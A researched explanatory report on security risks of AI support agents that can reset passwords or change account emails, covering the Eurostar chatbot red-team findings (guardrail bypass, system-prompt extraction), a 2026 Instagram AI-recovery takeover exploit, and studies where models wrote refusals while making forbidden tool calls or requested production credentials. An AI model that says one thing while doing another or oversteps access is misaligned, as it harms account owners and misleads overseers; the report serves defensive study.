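# Security risks of AI agents that can reset passwords, change email addresses or retrieve account data

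## What changes when an AI can act on an account

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it take actions as well as produce text. A support agent is an AI agent that a company runs to serve its customers or staff, and support staff are the people who do the same work. Some support agents only answer questions, while others can reset a password, change the email address on an account or look up a customer's record. A personal agent acts for one user, often with that user's own logins or mailbox.

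A company identifies its customers mainly through their accounts, so anyone who can log in to an account can usually read its messages, use its stored payment details and change its settings. Account takeover means gaining control of someone else's account. Criminals have long done this by stealing passwords or persuading support staff to help them. When an AI support agent can change accounts, criminals can also try to manipulate it into giving them access. The agent can also give the wrong person access by mistake.

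*When AI Agents Take Actions*, a feature in the trade publication CX Today (Willing, 2026), contrasts older support chatbots, which gave scripted answers and never touched an account, with newer agents that issue refunds, change account details and reset passwords themselves. With the older chatbots, a customer who wanted to move money or change data went to a human employee, who decided whether to allow the change and then made it. Connecting a model to the account system automates making the change, but someone or something must still be responsible for deciding whether to allow it.

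### The path of one request

In an invented example, a customer of an online shop types "I can't log in" into the support chat. The mechanics follow OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, which divides the process into five steps.

1. The shop's program sends the customer's message to the model, along with the shop's standing instructions and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a set of inputs. This shop offers one tool that looks up an account and another that sends a password-reset link.
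2. The model picks the reset tool and produces a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in its inputs, such as an account number. Nothing has happened to the account yet.
3. The shop's program reads the tool call and carries it out. It creates the link and emails it to the address on file, meaning the address that the shop had recorded for the account before this request came in.
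4. The program sends the result back to the model.
5. The model writes a reply telling the customer to check their inbox, or it makes a further tool call and the cycle repeats.

The model only requests a password reset, and ordinary software with access to the account database carries it out. OpenAI's examples of tools include a weather lookup, a fetch of account details for a given user and a refund for a lost order, all of which use the same request format. If a refund needs more safeguards than a weather query, the company deploying the agent has to build them into the code that carries out the request.

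Two checks should happen before that step takes effect. Authentication checks that someone is who they say they are, and authorization determines whether an identified person or program may do a particular thing. The customer in the example cannot authenticate in the normal way because they cannot log in. The shop instead authenticates them by sending the link to the email address on file, since only someone who can open that mailbox can use the link. The program that executes the call should check authorization. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, gives the general rule in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. The systems that receive an agent's requests should check every one against policy instead of relying on the model to decide what it may do.

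Adding one input to the reset tool, the address to which the link should go, could undo all this. The model would fill in the address from the conversation, and a program that trusted it would email a working link to whoever was typing. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model supply values that their own code already knows, such as the order number in a refund. OpenAI presents this as a way to reduce the model's work, but it also improves security because nobody can talk the model into changing a value it doesn't supply.

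### Account recovery as a second way in

Account recovery is the process that restores access to someone who can no longer log in. It has to work without the password, so it is a second way into the account, and an intruder can choose whichever way is weaker. Rao (2025), in *Lost and Found*, a talk for the Black Hat security conference, argued that login has moved from passwords towards fingerprints, face recognition and passkeys (cryptographic keys that replace the password), while recovery still relies on text messages and email. The company does not control those channels and cannot know whether an intruder already controls them. Rao also said that four in five users had forgotten at least one credential in the previous 90 days, which partly explains why companies want to automate recovery.

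Some services give customers a recovery code in advance, which the US standards agency NIST defines as a secret for recovering an account when the subscriber can no longer authenticate. This helps customers who kept the code. Many websites instead rely mainly on email for recovery, and Li, Wang and Sun describe the registered mailbox as a single point of failure for a user's other accounts in *Email as a Master Key*.

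Whoever controls an account's email address can usually take control of its password. They can request a reset, open the emailed link and choose a new password without knowing the old one. The same is true if the company emails a one-time code, a short code that works once and soon expires. Two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second proof besides the password at login, prevents this kind of takeover only if the recovery process leaves the second proof in place. Changing the email address also cuts the real owner off from later warnings and reset links, which go to the new address. The Instagram incident of April to May 2026 involved an AI-assisted account recovery tool.

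Retrieving account data doesn't change who controls the account, but the harm from giving that data to the wrong person is harder to reverse than an unauthorized email change, which the company can undo. A stranger who learns the owner's home address or date of birth keeps that information, and other companies may accept it as proof of identity.

### Harm from words and harm from actions

When a chatbot gives a wrong or offensive answer, the harm depends on the reader, who may disbelieve the answer, check it or complain. A change to an account record takes effect as soon as the program executes the call. Miguel Fornes of the security company Surfshark, whom Willing interviewed, called this a leap "from content to consequence". Fornes and the others in that feature work for vendors, but the distinction doesn't depend on their commercial interests.

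An AI's ability to act on an account matters because companies have mostly built their safeguards around text. Suppose a stranger asks a shop's agent to change the email address on somebody else's account. The agent makes the change and politely confirms it. A filter that checks the conversation for abuse, falsehood or dangerous advice will find nothing, because the reply is courteous and accurate. Even the request may be word for word what the real owner would have typed. The change is harmful because the account belongs to someone else, which the conversation doesn't show.

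An AI agent's written reply can also contradict its actions. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mock tools in six regulated fields such as finance and law, then pressed them to retrieve or release protected data. It scored the final text and the tool calls separately. All six models sometimes refused in writing after making the forbidden call. Extra safety instructions made this less common, but 219 cases remained. When the instructions encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 written refusals (79%) came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

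*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on each harmful request in two separate runs, one as plain chat and one with tools available. Of the requests a model refused in chat, the share that led to an unsafe tool call in the matching run ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B, and did not follow model size. An internal signal associated with refusal weakened in four of the five models when tools were present. Restoring it prevented some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all.

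In both experiments, a model could score well by making few tool calls. Under neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, far ahead of the other five models, but mainly because it often made no calls at all. In runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls between 11% and 24% of the time. Command R 7B also scored well because it seldom used tools. A company can't rely on this for a support agent, which has to use tools to do its job.

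Newer models have replaced those that Cartagena and Teixeira tested, and neither team studied account recovery, so the percentages are weak evidence about any support agent now in service. The case for scoring actions separately from text is stronger, and one recorded run illustrates it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised an attempt to manipulate it, stated that it should follow proper security practice, and then requested four sets of production credentials, reasoning that the access controls would determine whether the user had permission. The controls blocked the reads, but Cartagena and Teixeira note that the same calls would have succeeded without them. Across the whole experiment, active blocking had no detectable effect on how often models attempted forbidden calls, but it did reduce the amount of personal data in their replies.

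### The confused deputy and prompt injection

Security engineers knew a version of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output wiped out the billing records.

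A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone leads into using its privileges for a person who lacks them. Hardy traced the confusion to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user's and its own. The compiler had no way to specify which one it meant to use for a given file. Blocking particular file names would not have helped for long, since sensitive files came and went and some users had a legitimate reason to write to that directory. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. Users would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not give it one they did not have.

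A support agent can fall into the same position. It accesses the account database with its own credentials, which may cover every customer, while the person in the chat supplies the account name. If the database checks only the agent's credentials, it will approve requests for any account they cover, whoever is asking. OWASP recommends running an action for a user in that user's context, with the fewest privileges necessary, which is close to Hardy's principle. This works well for customers who have logged in, but account recovery is harder because a locked-out customer has not proven any authority that the agent could act under.

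Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. The outsider may type the text into the chat or, in indirect prompt injection, leave it in something the model will read later, such as an email or a document. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a CV whose hidden text tells a recruitment system to approve the candidate.

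That title refers to an older attack, in which someone enters database commands into a field meant for data. Developers can stop that attack completely because a database can keep commands and data separate. A language model has no such separation, since it receives everything as one run of text and predicts what comes next, wherever each part came from. David C therefore calls these models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix, though training and filters make it less likely to work. A company that gives a model tools should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to them, and should focus mainly on safeguards outside the model that limit what those tools can do.

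An attacker can take over an account without injecting hidden instructions. If a stranger simply asks the agent to change another person's account and the change goes through, authentication has failed.

### Excessive agency

OWASP calls the wider weakness excessive agency, the vulnerability that lets damaging actions follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever caused the model to malfunction. The cause can be an injected instruction or a plain error.

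Excessive functionality means that a tool can do more than the task needs. OWASP's example is a document reader that can also modify and delete documents. Another example is an agent that explains bills but has a tool for changing email addresses. Excessive permissions mean that a tool has more access to other systems than it needs, as when software meant to serve one user connects through a privileged account that can reach everybody's files. Excessive autonomy means that a high-impact action goes ahead with no independent check, as when a support agent replaces an email address without confirmation from the old one.

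Limiting an agent's tools, limiting its permissions or requiring the user's approval can each be enough to stop an attack. OWASP describes an assistant that summarises a user's email but whose tool can also send messages. A malicious incoming email can therefore lead it to forward private information. A tool that can only read email, read-only permission at the mail service, or a rule that the user must press "send" would each prevent this. Logs and limits on the number of actions reduce the damage but do not prevent the attack.

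Excessive agency rose from sixth to third in OWASP's 2026 ranking of risks in language-model applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Prompt injection stayed first, although it would have fallen outside the top ten if the ranking had used only recorded incidents. OWASP says few clean cases reach public databases because teams work hard to prevent prompt injection. That may be right, but there would also be few recorded cases if the risk were smaller. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that backs the project, called excessive agency the risk on which expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly.

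### Eurostar's chatbot

Eurostar's website chatbot is a useful contrast because it had weak defences but almost no agency. Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners examined it under the train operator's vulnerability reporting programme. Willing (2025), in *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*, reports four flaws. The server checked only the newest message in a conversation, so Donald could alter earlier ones and get past the guardrails, the filters that screen out disallowed content. Prompt injection then revealed the bot's hidden instructions and the name of the underlying model. The chat window rendered web code from the model's answers without cleaning it, and the server accepted invented identifiers for conversations and messages. Donald thought the last two flaws could let an attacker plant code in another customer's chat, but did not test the full attack.

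The loss stayed small because the chatbot could reach so little. Eurostar told City AM that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that a customer login protected all data (*Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed*). Donald's findings are consistent with the company's account, since the injection exposed no other user's data, but Pen Test Partners said it had not tried to access other people's conversations.

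*Eurostar chatbot analysis*, a critique of the disclosure, accepts that the unsafe handling of web code is a real bug and treats most of the other findings as material for an internal review. The two sides roughly agree on severity, since Donald conceded that the issues were not desperately serious. Donald was more concerned about what would happen once such a chatbot could handle personal data or account details. Pen Test Partners first reported the flaws on 11 June 2025 and went nearly a month without an answer, according to City AM. Eurostar later made fixes, though Donald was not sure that they covered every flaw.

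## Instagram's AI-assisted recovery tool, April to May 2026

Meta's support tool for Instagram users who could not log in was able to email them password-reset links. This gave it much more power than Eurostar's chatbot, which could do little harm because it had access to so little. In the spring of 2026, Meta's tool sent reset links to strangers, who used them to take over as many as 20,225 accounts.

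### Why Meta automated account support

People who lose a Facebook or Instagram account have long struggled to get help from anyone at Meta. On 5 March 2024 the attorneys general of 40 US states and Washington, D.C. complained about this to Meta's chief legal officer, Jennifer Newstead, in a letter available from the National Association of Attorneys General as *Meta Account Takeovers and Lockouts* (2024). New York's office received 73 complaints about takeovers on Meta's platforms in 2019, 783 in 2023 and 128 in January 2024 alone. Between 2022 and 2023 complaints rose by 740% in Vermont, 330% in North Carolina, 270% in Pennsylvania and 256% in Illinois. The letter doesn't include the totals behind those percentages. These figures count people who complained to a state office, so they reflect frustration with Meta's support as well as the number of takeovers.

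The attorneys general quoted some of the complaints. One Facebook user said that an intruder had replaced the account's email address and removed its phone number, and that none of Meta's online recovery methods worked. A business owner lost $500 to an intruder who ran advertisements from the account. The owner got the money back, but Meta had suspended the account and did not answer the owner's request for help. Another user had spent two years sending letters, phoning and filling in appeal forms.

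The attorneys general wrote, "We refuse to operate as the customer service representatives of your company." They wanted Meta to spend substantially more on preventing takeovers and helping victims. They also noted that complaints had risen around the time Meta announced about 11,000 layoffs in November 2022, but they did not claim to know of a connection.

The letter contained no request for automation. In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram*, posted on 4 December 2025, Meta conceded that its support had not always met expectations and announced a single support hub for both apps. It also announced an optional selfie video to prove identity during recovery, and said it was testing an AI support assistant, first on Facebook.

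Meta then released the assistant generally on 19 March 2026, promising help "from start to finish" and replies typically in under five seconds (Meta, 2026). The assistant could reset passwords and update profile settings on Facebook, and would do so on Instagram "in the future". Meta said it had also begun offering the assistant to people who needed help logging in to either service, starting with select cases in the US and Canada. In the same announcement, Meta promised that people would keep making the most critical decisions about enforcing content rules, such as appeals against disabled accounts, but it made no equivalent promise about account recovery.

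The 2024 complaints also help explain why a recovery tool might accept a new email address. In several of them, the intruder had already replaced the address on file, so a reset link sent there would have gone to the intruder. A tool that uses only the current address cannot help these victims, but accepting a new one requires other proof of identity, such as an older address, a familiar device or the selfie video.

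### Which tool failed

Most news coverage blamed the general assistant. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026), the attackers exploited a flaw in the Meta AI support assistant launched in March.

Meta used a different name for the AI-assisted Instagram recovery system, "High Touch Support" (HTS), in its *Incident Notification* (2026), which a company lawyer sent to Nebraska's attorney general on 5 June. A third name, "IG Forgot Password Chat", appears in internal documents described by Isaac and Tan (2026) in a *New York Times* article, *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*. According to those documents, Meta paused an experiment with that name after the attacks.

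It is unclear how the three are related. The Forgot Password Chat may be the internal name for HTS, or it may be one of several ways into a larger system. The second reading seems to fit the wording better, because the internal documents mention other "entrypoints" that would stay available, and in the notice Meta promised to repair a check in "the Instagram recovery entry point". Meta also hasn't explained whether HTS is the login help it announced in March or a separate product. Below, "the recovery tool" means HTS.

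### The missing check

People who were locked out of Instagram could ask the recovery tool to email them a password-reset link. Meta's system should have refused to send the link if the address they supplied did not match the one on file. According to Meta, a bug prevented the system from properly checking that the addresses matched. It sent the link to the supplied address, and whoever received it could choose a new password. If the account's owner had not turned on two-factor authentication, the new password was enough to log in.

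The invented shop's reset tool would have had the same weakness if it had sent the link to an address the requester gave in the conversation, because opening the link would then have shown only that the requester could read their own email.

Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, described a one-time code instead of a link and reported that the assistant added the new address to the account. Meta's notice mentions neither detail. If a support tool can add addresses, the fix must check against an address that the company held before the conversation began, because the current record may already include the attacker's.

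An intruder could see the owner's contact details, date of birth, private messages, activity history and linked accounts. Meta told regulators that it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had accessed. Intruders could also read what other people had written to the owner in private messages, but Meta's count of affected users does not include those people.

Many attackers wanted the usernames themselves. Short names from Instagram's early years, known as "OG handles", sell as collectibles in a grey market. TechCrunch's *Instagram is alerting users who were targeted by hackers* (2026) found common forenames and country names among the apparently stolen handles. Thieves previously had to deceive the owner, take over the owner's phone number or bribe someone at a telecom company. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers told their Telegram followers that the stolen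 names were worth more than half a million dollars, but sellers have reason to exaggerate.

Other attackers wanted an audience and posted pro-Iranian messages from the account of John Bentivegna, the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. The cosmetics retailer Sephora and the home security company SimpliSafe also lost control of their accounts. The best-known victim was the Obama White House account, dormant since 2017, but it may have been hacked another way. The Next Web reported that Meta confirmed the hack but disputed that it involved the recovery tool.

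### How many accounts

The form Meta submitted in Maine, published in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), gives an official total of 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine. Meta also reported 37 people in Nebraska. It counted users there if someone had reset their password through the tool, they had no two-factor authentication, and an unauthorized person had probably entered their account. Meta called the Nebraska count an upper bound because some of the logins may have come from real owners using the tool as intended. SecurityWeek applied the same caution to the official total.

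It is unclear from the Maine form whether 20,225 is a worldwide figure. Maine and Nebraska together account for about 1% of the US population but only 0.3% of the people counted. This suggests many victims lived outside the United States, although victims would also be unevenly spread across the states if attackers picked accounts for their usernames.

Citing the internal documents, Isaac and Tan reported that the attack affected about 34,000 accounts and that hackers breached 20,000 of them, which matches the official total. They did not explain what happened to the other 14,000. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) reports that hackers could request resets for accounts with two-factor authentication but could not get into them, so some of the 14,000 were probably protected this way. The headline of Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI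 to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) therefore overstates the number of accounts hackers entered.

More than 3,500 accounts also had their usernames changed. An owner's ordinary password reset would not change a username, so 3,500 is a rough minimum for the number of hostile takeovers, and Meta's maximum is 20,225.

According to the Maine form, the breach began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May, 44 days later. The 20,225 accounts average out to about 460 a day, but the attacks were not steady. Krebs on Security reported that word of the method began to spread across several Telegram channels on 31 May, and MacRumors (2026) reported that takeovers increased during the short time it was public. If half the takeovers happened in the last two days, the rate would have been about 240 a day for six weeks and then about 5,000 a day. This split is only an illustration, because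 Meta gave regulators no daily figures.

According to Meta, the system should have rejected every request that named an address not associated with the account. A count of reset links sent to such addresses would therefore have revealed the fault as soon as it rose above zero, even at the lower rate. Meta did not tell regulators why it took until 31 May to find the fault. Its March announcement had described an AI system that prevented a takeover by connecting a login from a new location with a changed password and profile edits. That system, whatever it covered, did not stop these attacks in time.

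### When the takeovers started and stopped

Sources disagree about when the abuse began. Meta gives 17 April, but Engadget and MacRumors both cite reporting by the news site 404 Media that hackers knew of the flaw in March. The text of Isaac and Tan's article says a group of hackers discovered the bug in May, but a photo caption says March. The first report on the Maine filing, this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026), called the abuse "months-long", although Meta's dates cover about six weeks.

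The March and April dates are compatible because Telegram users could have discussed the flaw for weeks before the first takeover that Meta traced. May is too late for the discovery if Meta's date is right, but it matches the time when the method reached a wide audience.

Sources also disagree about when the attacks ended. Meta told regulators that on 31 May, the day it identified the attacks, it disabled the tool and cancelled every outstanding reset link that the faulty code had produced. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, said on Monday 1 June that the issue was fixed. According to TechCrunch, more users reported stolen accounts on Tuesday 2 June, and members of a Telegram channel claimed that the method still worked.

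Some Telegram users alleged that Meta had only removed a button from the app and left the system behind it reachable. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* repeated the claim. It contradicts what Meta told regulators four days later, and some of the people making it were selling stolen handles. The later reports may have other explanations, since some owners may have noticed an earlier takeover only on the Tuesday and others may have lost their accounts in a different way. TechCrunch warned that it was hard to know whether all the accounts had been hacked with the same technique.

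### Whether two-factor authentication held

In early coverage, The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reported that two-factor authentication "was bypassed entirely". Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, said that a secondary account with a four-letter username was hijacked after Meta announced the fix, even though two-factor authentication was on. Android Authority concluded that users had no real way to protect themselves.

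Meta maintained that an intruder could log in with a reset password only if the account's owner had not enabled two-factor authentication. Krebs on Security reported that the hackers who published a video of the method also said it had failed against every account with a second login step. They were boasting about the method and had no obvious reason to understate what it could do. Engadget corrected its own report on 10 June to say that hackers could request resets for protected accounts but could not take them over.

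Meta's count of 20,225 covers only users without two-factor authentication, so it would omit any protected account that an intruder had entered. Wong's claim therefore remains open, though a different method of attack would explain it just as well. For most users, the evidence favours Meta. Two-factor authentication protected an account even after a stranger had reset its password, because the recovery tool left the second login check in place. Krebs on Security judged that even a code sent by text message, the weakest form Instagram offers, would probably have stopped the attack.

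### The dispute over the cause

Meta told regulators that the tool "itself worked properly and functioned as intended", and said the bug was in a "separate code path". Stone acknowledged to the *New York Times* that some back-end checks had failed, but said "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift disagreed. In Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026), he called the incident a "foundational architecture failure" in which Meta had given the model privileged actions without privileged access controls. His view still overlaps with Meta's explanation, because a rule that compares two addresses before a password reset is an access control, and both sides agree that it failed.

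Meta and Westnedge differ over whether Meta had built the control. Meta wrote that the system did not "properly verify" the address and that it would "fix the authentication check", which implies that a check existed but failed. If so, Westnedge's description is too strong. The criticism of the architecture still stands, because one faulty check was enough to give strangers access to thousands of accounts, and no other safeguard exposed the error for six weeks.

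MacRumors reported that in some cases the system asked for a selfie as proof of identity, and attackers defeated that check as well. Meta's notice does not mention selfies. If the report is right, Meta's explanation, a bug in comparing email addresses, would not explain why this second control failed.

Whether the tool "worked properly" depends on what Meta counts as part of it. The model may have understood requests and passed them on, as its designers wanted. But the locked-out user was dealing with the whole system, which changed who controlled an account without verifying who was asking. Meta contained the attack by disabling the AI tool, so the faulty code was evidently accessible through the tool.

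Meta did not say whether anything besides the AI tool could reach that code. If an ordinary web form also used it, the AI had little to do with the flaw, and a stranger could have exploited it through the form. If only the AI tool used it, Meta created the weakness by connecting the tool to account recovery, and a better model would not have helped. Meta is reviewing similar recovery processes across its platforms, so it evidently thinks the mistake could exist elsewhere.

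The notice does not support calling the attack prompt injection, as experts who spoke to Reuters did. The person in the chat was the kind of user the tool was built to serve, asking for a service it offered. Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote in a blog post that the case hardly qualified as prompt injection. Willison objected to Meta giving a support bot the power to hand over an account in a single exchange.

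The attack may still have been partly prompt injection, because Meta has not published the instructions it gave the model. If those instructions required the model to confirm ownership before requesting a reset, the attackers got the model to violate them. Even then, a working address check would have stopped the reset link. The older concept of the confused deputy describes the case better, because the tool used Meta's authority over an account on behalf of someone who had none.

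The security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026) that chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for account recovery. He accepted that Meta had probably blocked this particular tactic, but argued that many others remain and that nobody can block them as a class. If Meta's explanation is accurate, the incident is weak evidence for his conclusion, because a correct check outside the model would have protected these accounts even if the model had treated everything users said as true.

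Schneier's argument is stronger for people who can no longer use the email address on file, because the company has to weigh other evidence of who they are. If it leaves that judgment to a language model, an attacker can try to persuade the model, and comparing two email addresses won't catch the error. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecom company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that chatbots share this weakness with human support staff, who have also let intruders into accounts. The Next Web was therefore too confident in claiming that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity.

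Several critics also blamed Meta's job cuts. Android Authority cited more than 8,000 recent layoffs and unconfirmed reports that Instagram's trust and safety division had shrunk by 60%. Like the attorneys general in 2024, the critics could point to the timing but had no evidence that the layoffs caused the problem.

This account relies heavily on a short document by a Meta lawyer. Meta had an interest in blaming a fixable bug rather than its decision to automate account recovery, and it declined to give Reuters more detail. The missing address check is the best-supported part of Meta's explanation because it is embarrassing to admit and matches what the attackers showed publicly. Meta's claim that the AI was not at fault has much less support, since outsiders haven't seen the model's instructions or tool calls.

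### What Meta turned off and what it left running

After disabling the tool and cancelling the reset links, Meta required authentication at a security checkpoint before anyone could use a potentially affected account again. It also told the owners to choose new passwords. Meta promised that, before relaunching the tool, it would make the system check the supplied address against existing account information before starting any reset. This would fix the bug Meta described, but the notice mentions no second safeguard, such as a waiting period or confirmation from the old address, in case the repaired check fails.

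Instagram began emailing warnings to victims in the first days of June. The Maine Attorney General lists 19 June as the date of formal notification and records that Meta offered no identity theft protection. Some people who had lost accounts said they had no way to reach a human for help, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, which first revealed the attacks. Wong told Reuters that restoring an account took only 5 to 10 minutes, but this may not be typical, since Wong is a well-known researcher who used to work at Meta.

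Meta agreed to "leave all products on" except the Forgot Password Chat, according to its internal documents. Isaac and Tan also reported that Meta had just introduced a "business agent", which lets other companies use chatbots to take bookings and complete transactions. In September 2026 Meta was still advertising the general support assistant, including its ability to reset passwords, change contact information and help people regain access. The product page listed these functions as available on Facebook and "coming soon to Instagram".

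That decision is easier to defend if the assistant helps many more people than the faulty tool harmed. Meta told the *New York Times* that its automated agents had raised the number of users in the US and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% in 2025. Meta's December 2025 post instead said that the "relative success rate" of hacked account recovery had risen by more than 30%. A 30% relative rise could be from 40% to 52%, or from 10% to 13%. Meta did not publish the starting rate or the number of people who tried to recover accounts.

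The improvement also came before the March 2026 release, while Meta was still testing the assistant on Facebook. In the December post, Meta attributed it to a broader redesign, with better recognition of familiar devices, clearer guidance and more ways to prove identity. The figure is therefore not evidence about the assistant or the Instagram recovery tool, though it may show that automation in general helped people recover their accounts. Meta also did not explain how it decides that a recovery has succeeded. If it counted every completed password reset, a takeover through the faulty tool would count as a success.

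As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no publicly known lawsuit over the incident, letter from US senators, or inquiry by Ireland's data protection regulator, which supervises Meta in the European Union. It is unclear whether Meta has relaunched the recovery tool. Like the March announcement, the September product page lists login help for select cases in the US and Canada, but the page does not mention High Touch Support.

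## Support staff with the same powers: Twitter in 2020 and Clorox in 2023

Intruders were taking over accounts through company support long before AI agents did support work. In July 2020, a group led by a 17-year-old deceived employees of Twitter (now X) and used the company's support tools to seize well-known accounts. In August 2023, according to a lawsuit, help-desk workers gave an intruder passwords to the network of Clorox, which makes cleaning products. These cases are a human baseline for judging Meta's recovery tool and other AI agents.

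### How callers got into Twitter

The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates several of the cryptocurrency companies whose accounts the hackers hijacked, published an investigation in October 2020. It found that on 14 and 15 July the hackers phoned Twitter employees and posed as the company's IT help desk. They claimed to be fixing a problem with the VPN, the private connection that staff used to reach the company network from home. The story was plausible. Such problems had been common since Twitter switched to remote work, according to the DFS findings quoted in TechTarget's *Twitter hackers posed as IT staff, used VPN issues as a lure*.

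The callers directed employees to a copy of Twitter's login page, which captured their passwords, and some employees approved the second-factor prompt that followed. Four employees gave up their credentials, according to *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial Services' Report* (Cooley, 2020). The first of them could not change user accounts, but the hackers used that login to read internal pages about Twitter's systems, then called employees who had the access they wanted. More than 1,000 employees had suitable access, according to *More than 1,000 Twitter employees had the security access needed* (ITPro, 2020).

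The 17-year-old told a prospective customer "I work for Twitter", according to an FBI affidavit in the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2021) against another participant. DFS found no evidence that any employee knowingly helped.

### What the tools could change

Twitter's internal tools showed an account's email address, phone number and login IP address. According to BTW Media's *The console behind the public conversation*, which draws on the DFS report, authorized employees could also use the tools to change the email address, reset the password and turn two-factor authentication on or off. These powers are broader than those Meta has acknowledged for its recovery tool.

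Lucky225, a security researcher who owned the username @6, had set Twitter to require codes from an authentication app. Lucky225 told Krebs on Security (2020) that Twitter's tools let the attackers replace the account's email address without notifying the owner and then switch off two-factor authentication. Meta's recovery tool left two-factor authentication in place, but Twitter's staff tools could remove it, so the app codes did not protect @6 once the attackers had access to those tools.

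The hackers targeted 130 accounts. They posted from 45, opened the private-message inboxes of 36 and downloaded the full data archives of seven, according to Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020). These groups can overlap. The hackers also requested archives for another 52 accounts but did not get them. CPO Magazine's *July Twitter Hack Began With Stolen VPN Credentials* attributes this to a Twitter policy of following up such requests manually. If that is right, a slow human check stopped 52 of 59 attempts to take an archive, or 88%, even though the hackers already had full use of the support tools.

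The scheme began as a trade in short usernames, which many of the Instagram attackers also wanted six years later. For a fee, the teenager would replace an account's email address with the buyer's. The teenager told investigators that the group made about $40,000 this way. Krebs on Security found that a forum user was advertising an email change on any Twitter account for $250 in the days before the attack. On the afternoon of 15 July, the hackers moved on to the accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk and others, and posted promises to double any bitcoin that followers sent. They collected about $118,000. Four cryptocurrency companies blocked a further $1.35 million in attempted payments, according to BTW Media, so the sum stolen is a poor measure of what the access was worth.

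### What Twitter did afterwards

Twitter first cut its employees' access to internal systems and stopped many verified accounts from posting or changing passwords. This contained the attack but also silenced legitimate users. BTW Media cites a report that the US National Weather Service could not send a tornado advisory through its account. Two weeks later, Twitter was still restricting its support tools and warned that it would be slower to help people with account problems.

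In September 2020 Twitter said it had tightened checks on staff with access to sensitive tools and required specific justifications for looking at customer data. It had also expanded its monitoring for suspicious logins and added two mandatory training courses for people with access to non-public information. The switch to security keys addressed the July attack most directly, because these physical devices work only with the genuine login site and not with a copy of it. TechTarget reported in 2021 that Twitter had enrolled all 5,500 of its internal employee accounts within a month of the cutover date.

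DFS thought that either security keys or a rule requiring a second employee to verify sensitive changes could have prevented the breach. Security keys keep strangers from logging in as staff, but they don't stop an employee from making the wrong change for a convincing caller. A second employee might catch that mistake. Twitter did not mention requiring a second check in its September post.

DFS also criticised Twitter's management for having had no chief information security officer since December 2019 and for making no significant change to the company's defences after the move to remote work in March 2020, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Cybersecurity Lessons from the Twitter Hack*. The regulator was arguing at the time for a new agency to supervise large social media companies, which gave it a reason to emphasise Twitter's failings. Still, Twitter's own description of the attack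 matches that of DFS on the phone calls, the two rounds of deception and the number of accounts.

### Clorox's lawsuit against Cognizant

At Twitter, the callers stole employees' logins and operated the tools themselves. Clorox alleges that an intruder asked the help desk for a password and got one, which is simpler and closer to the Instagram case.

The IT company Cognizant ran Clorox's help desk from 2013 to 2023 and handled problems with passwords and two-factor authentication. Its workers had to verify callers through a Clorox identity system called MyID and notify the relevant people after a reset, according to Today's General Counsel's *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* (2025). The Record reported that Clorox says it told Cognizant never to reset anyone's credentials without first verifying who they were.

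Clorox sued Cognizant in a California state court on 22 July 2025. It alleges that an intruder phoned the help desk on 11 August 2023 and that staff reset passwords without any check. The complaint includes three partial transcripts, in which one worker replies, "So let me provide the password to you". Staff allegedly didn't even ask for the caller's employee number or manager's name, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025).

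Clorox is suing Cognizant for $380 million plus punitive damages and attributes the attack to the criminal group Scattered Spider, according to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025). Clorox says the attack paralysed its business operations and accuses Cognizant of responding incompetently to the intrusion. Clorox has already recovered $100 million from insurers.

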